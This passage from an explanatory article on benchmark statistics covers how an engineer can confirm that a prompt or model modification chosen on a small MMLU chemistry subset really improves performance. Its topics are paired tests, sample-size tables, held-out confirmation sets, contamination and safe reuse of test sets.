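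2. Freeze the winner and the original, including the prompt, worked examples, checkpoint and scoring method. Any later change, even to fix an obvious fault in the prompt, creates a new configuration.
3. Set aside a confirmation set, and remove any questions that repeat ones in the selection set.
4. Choose the statistical test, the significance threshold and the number of questions.
5. Run both configurations on the same questions with the same software. A published score for the original won't do, because its prompt and scoring may differ.
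6. Report the paired difference with its 95% interval, whatever the result.
7. Discard the selection score.

Averaging the old and new results is an easy mistake to make because it uses all the data, but it keeps part of any lucky gain from the selection set. If luck added 4 points to the winner's gain on that set, averaging it with the gain from a confirmation set of the same size would leave 2 of those points in the average.

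Besides the figures Miller asks developers to publish, the engineer should report how many questions were gained and how many were lost, so that readers can run the sign test. The SIREN method of Zhang and colleagues applies the same separation to a whole shortlist.

### How many questions it takes

Let v be the paired variance for one question, so that the standard error of the gain on n questions is √(v/n). A gain is significant at the 5% level if it measures more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, bad luck would push the measured gain below the threshold half the time. A bell-curve error falls more than 0.84 standard errors below zero 20% of the time, so the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time. This 80% is the test's power. The true gain δ must therefore be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × √(v/n),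 and rearranging gives:

n = 7.85 × v/δ²

When the gain is small, v is very nearly the share of discordant questions. The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power:

| Share of discordant questions | Gain of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 |
| 16% | 50,200 | 12,600 | 3,140 | 1,400 |
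| 21% | 65,900 | 16,500 | 4,120 | 1,830 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. At 10% discordance, the full MMLU has enough questions to detect a one-point gain but fewer than half the number needed for a half-point gain. The bottom row is typical of two unrelated models that score near 70%, and for them the full MMLU is slightly too small to detect even a one-point gain.

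Miller works through a similar case with a variance of 1/9, finds that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That advice is sound for differences of about three points, but with the same variance, detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700 questions.

Averaging several answers per question reduces the part of v that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In another of Miller's examples, which uses 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest gain detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. For questions in related groups, Miller gives a version of the formula that uses the clustered variance.

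The engineer needs to estimate the discordant share before the test. If the winner and the original gave different results on 10 of the 100 chemistry questions, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 5,500 questions if the true share is 7%, and about 10,200 if it is 13%. MMLU's 1,540 validation questions would give a much more precise estimate without using up any of the test set.

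The target gain should be the smallest one that would justify adopting the new version, not the gain measured in the search. A confirmation set sized to detect the measured 5-point gain would need about 310 questions. But the earlier shrinkage estimate put the winner's true gain at only about one point, and a test with 310 questions would detect a one-point gain about 8% of the time.

A one-sided test, which checks only for gains, needs about 6,200 questions to detect a one-point gain, compared with 7,850 for a two-sided test. It needs fewer because it is more lenient, giving a version that is no better a 5% chance of passing as an improvement instead of 2.5%. Either test is defensible if the engineer chooses it in advance.

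### Confirming five finalists instead of one

The chemistry scores were so noisy that the best of the forty versions may well have missed first place, so the engineer might want to test the top five. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, each finalist needs a p-value below 0.01, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors and the multiplier in the formula from 7.85 to 11.68.

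| | One finalist | Five finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for a one-point gain at 10% discordance | 7,850 | 11,680 |
| Configurations to run, including the original | 2 | 6 |
| Total answers | 15,700 | 70,080 |

The test needs about 50% more questions and four and a half times as many answers. Choosing the best of the five by their confirmation scores also brings back some of the winner's curse. On about 14,000 questions, the largest measured gain among five equally good finalists would be 0.2 to 0.3 points too high on average, depending on how much of their error they share.

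It takes less testing to choose between the finalists on MMLU's validation questions and then confirm only the winner. With 1,540 questions, the paired standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 on the chemistry test, so this second round is about four times as precise as the original search. The engineer could also test the finalists in a fixed order, starting with the favourite, at the ordinary 5% level and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, but if the favourite fails, the engineer can't go on to the others.

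### The engineer's winner on the rest of MMLU

MMLU has 13,942 test questions outside college chemistry. Suppose the engineer claims that the winning version has a higher pooled average on these questions. If 10% of the answers change, the paired standard error is √(0.10/13,942), or 0.27 points, and the 95% margin is about 0.5 points. The margin would be the same even if the winner had been the best of a hundred versions, because the engineer didn't use these questions to choose it.

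The test would detect a true general gain of one point 96% of the time and a gain of 0.75 points 80% of the time. It would miss a gain of half a point slightly more than half the time.

Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's score | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Questions gained | 755 | 712 |
| Questions lost | 635 | 682 |
| Difference | +0.86 points | +0.22 points |
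| Paired standard error | 0.27 points | 0.27 points |
| 95% interval | +0.34 to +1.38 points | −0.31 to +0.74 points |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.42 |

If the held-out data confirm the gain, the engineer can report a general gain of about 0.9 points. This is less than a fifth of the chemistry gain, but it is much stronger evidence because 120 more right answers from 1,390 discordant questions is 3.2 standard errors. The report then includes the chemistry score of 55 only to explain how the engineer chose this version.

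The claim applies to the 56 subjects in the test. Extending it to academic subjects in general would also require accounting for the choice of subjects, which may widen the interval.

### Why an interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a gain

In the unconfirmed case, the engineer has no good evidence of an improvement but can't conclude that the modification does nothing, because the interval still includes gains of up to 0.74 points. The result does rule out a general gain of one point at the usual confidence level. If the engineer decided beforehand that anything smaller wasn't worth the trouble, that is enough to drop the modification.

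The engineer could conclude even less from a small confirmation set. Suppose the engineer finds 100 new chemistry questions, and the winner gains six and loses five. The measured gain is one point, with an interval from −5.5 to +7.5. This result is consistent with a true gain or loss of 5 points, so treating it as a failed replication would repeat the mistake of trusting the original score.

Showing that a gain is negligible, meaning below one point, takes as many questions as detecting a one-point gain. If the true gain is zero, the upper end of the 95% interval has an 80% chance of falling below one point only when one point is at least 2.80 standard errors. The sample-size formula uses the same condition, so at 10% discordance the test again needs 7,850 questions.

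### Testing a gain in chemistry alone

Testing on the rest of MMLU is a way to check for a general gain. But a modification might really help only with chemistry, for example because it involved extra training on chemistry textbooks. It could then add 5 points in college chemistry without changing the expected score on the other 13,942 questions. The engineer would need fresh chemistry questions to detect that gain.

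MMLU itself has few suitable held-out questions. Its validation set averages 27 questions per subject, and the roughly 200 high school chemistry questions are at an easier level. MMLU-Pro has more than 1,000 chemistry questions, but some come from MMLU, so the engineer would have to remove any that were in the selection set. Most of the MMLU-Pro questions also have ten options instead of four, which makes guessing less successful and could change how much the modification helps.

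Held-out questions could also come from practice exams published after the model's training, or from chemists writing new ones. Someone would have to check the answer keys, because more than 20 of the 100 original questions are faulty. If the modification happened to favour wrong answers marked as correct in those questions, its gain should disappear on a set without these errors.

With 1,000 new questions and 10% discordance, the smallest gain the test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 points. This is small enough to check the measured 5-point gain but not the more likely 1-point gain. Confirming a 1-point gain in a single subject may take more new questions than is practical to collect.

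### Choosing the confirmation questions

Unused questions from the same benchmark are the simplest choice. They remove the effect of luck in the selection, but they share the benchmark's question style, sources and common errors.

If there are no other questions, the engineer could use cross-validation, which means dividing the 100 chemistry questions into five groups of 20, picking the best version on four of the groups, rescoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each group has served once as the test. The average of the five gains is free of selection luck. However, the rounds may pick different versions, so the average estimates the gain from the engineer's way of picking a version, not the gain of the version that scored 55. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between the configuration that happened to win and the expected performance of the whole tuning procedure. Cross-validation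 also adds no information about other questions, so the 95% margin would still be at least 6 points.

Testing on a second benchmark helps catch a gain that depends on one test's format. If the gain doesn't hold there, as with the reversals in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, the result is harder to interpret because the two benchmarks may measure different abilities.

None of these choices reliably excludes contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. MMLU has been public since 2020, and other well-known benchmarks have the same problem. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists contamination and wrong reference answers among the reasons to distrust coding scores, and notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish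 its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For MMLU, that subset could be the questions that MMLU-Redux labels as sound. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, also makes recommendations on contamination, the limits of reused datasets, and the use of statistics to compare models.

New questions are the best protection, provided that they are written after the model's training and kept private. They may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the original model has to answer them too. Comparing the winner's new score with the original's old one would mix the effect of the modification with the difference in difficulty.

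| Confirmation data | Guards against selection luck | Guards against a gain tied to one test's style | Guards against memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused questions from the same benchmark | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-validation | Yes, for the way of picking | No | No |
| Second benchmark | Yes | Partly | Only if the model hasn't seen it |
| Newly written private questions | Yes | If their style differs | Yes |

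Contamination matters less when an engineer compares two versions of one model than when someone compares models from different companies. Rewording a prompt or running a layer twice adds no training data, so both versions were trained on the same questions and much of the resulting advantage cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the modification is further training on data that may contain MMLU questions.

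For unrelated models, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes another remedy, fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test. Hardt compares this to giving all students the same preparation for an exam. The test then measures how well the models perform after this preparation rather than as released.

### Using the same confirmation set again

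Suppose the engineer's first winner fails and a new search produces another. Testing the second winner on the same 13,942 questions from the rest of MMLU adds another chance of a false positive, although it avoids the need for new questions, which are expensive. If the engineer tested 20 winners that were no real improvement this way, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant gain would be about 40%.

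Detailed feedback makes the problem worse, but even a total score reveals a little about the answers. If someone submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions that reports only a total score, keeps the 50 or so that scored above half, and takes the majority answer on each question, the combined sheet would score about 57% on this test and about 50% on any other. The majority vote adds up the small amount of information from each score.

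The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, limits this leak. A competitor sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise sees the old score again. One version of the method uses the paired standard error as the step. For the engineer that would be about 0.27 points, so most small changes would leave the reported score unchanged. But one standard error is a much lower threshold than 1.96, so a new best score on the Ladder doesn't confirm a gain.

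*The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) describes another approach, in which analysts can query the confirmation set only through a differentially private algorithm. The algorithm adds random noise so that no single test question has much influence on the result. One version, called Thresholdout, compares a configuration's scores on the selection and confirmation sets. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the selection score. If they don't, the analyst sees a noisy confirmation score, but only a limited number of times.

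The guarantees hold even against a deliberate attack, which makes them loose. The Ladder's error bound is proportional to the cube root of log(kN)/N, where k is the number of submissions and N is the number of questions. For 100 submissions and 13,942 questions, the cube root is about 10 points before multiplying by a constant, so the bound is too loose to support a claim about a one-point gain.

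A simpler option is to have a colleague or a script run each test and report only pass or fail. As long as every earlier winner has failed, the engineer knows only that those winners failed, so an ordinary Bonferroni correction remains valid. Planning for up to 20 tests would raise the smallest significant gain from 0.52 to 0.81 points. After a pass, or after anyone looks at the results for individual questions, the next search needs a new confirmation set.

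### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused some public test sets thousands of times, with less overfitting than theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Models that scored higher on the old sets generally scored higher on the new ones too, and their leads were larger. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to slightly harder images, not to overuse of the old test sets.

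Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on a public set throughout the contest, and a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), van Gemert deliberately broke the rule against tuning training settings on test data, using two image benchmarks and three language tasks. This inflated scores, but often by little compared with other sources of noise, and in many cases it selected exactly the same model as tuning on a proper validation set would have. The ranking of models stayed essentially the same, so van Gemert suggests that test-set tuning may not invalidate a benchmark if everyone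 does it consistently.

That condition doesn't hold for the engineer, who compares the best of forty versions with a single untuned original, so only one side benefits from the search. CIFAR-10 also has 10,000 test images, a hundred times as many as college chemistry has questions, so its scores are much less noisy and picking the best of many versions inflates the result less. And a ranking can stay almost the same overall even if many neighbouring models change places. These studies give good reason not to panic about a large public test set, but they don't show that a one-point lead on a small one is real.

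Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, similarly argues in an essay that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carry over between datasets and accuracy figures don't. The main image models of the 2010s even kept their order when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a deliberately different set of noisy web images. This is a reason to check whether the difference between two configurations holds up on new data, instead of trying to reproduce the winner's score.

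However, Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to multi-task benchmarks for language models. Developers no longer control or disclose what their models saw in training, and combining many tasks into one ranking creates new problems. For example, adding weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. This can happen when the ranking uses each model's share of wins against the others, but not when it uses a plain average of accuracies, which doesn't depend on the other models. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, sums up Hardt's current view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

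### A noise band fixed before training

Researchers can also set a margin in advance to check that a modification does no harm. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Yadav and Smith (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce random outcomes with stated probabilities, such as flips of a biased coin. To check whether this training damaged the model's general abilities, they first tested the model on all 14,042 MMLU questions before training and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval of ±0.8 points around its score. They treated any later score inside that interval as within the noise.

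| Configuration | MMLU score | Change | Within the 0.8-point band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4% | | |
| Their training method | 58.3% | −0.1 points | Yes |
| Conventional supervised training | 48.2% | −10.2 points | No |

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on opinion surveys and draws of coloured balls from an urn. Its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, which they reported as a loss caused by the training. They had fixed the noise band beforehand, so they couldn't widen it to cover the drop. They set a band in the same way for IFEval, a 541-prompt test of following instructions. That band was plus or minus 3.3 points, so a rise of 1.6 points counted as noise.

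The band could be more precise, because it describes the uncertainty in the original model's score rather than in the change. A margin of 0.8 points is about right for a paired comparison in which 23% of the answers change, which is typical of unrelated models at this level of accuracy. If the training changed only 10% of the answers, the paired margin would be 0.5 points, and a real loss of 0.6 or 0.7 points could be mistaken for noise because it falls within the wider band. The paired interval for the measured change of −0.1 points would then run from about −0.6 to +0.4, which rules out a loss of a full point but not of half a point. Arabi and colleagues could calculate this interval from the answers they already have.
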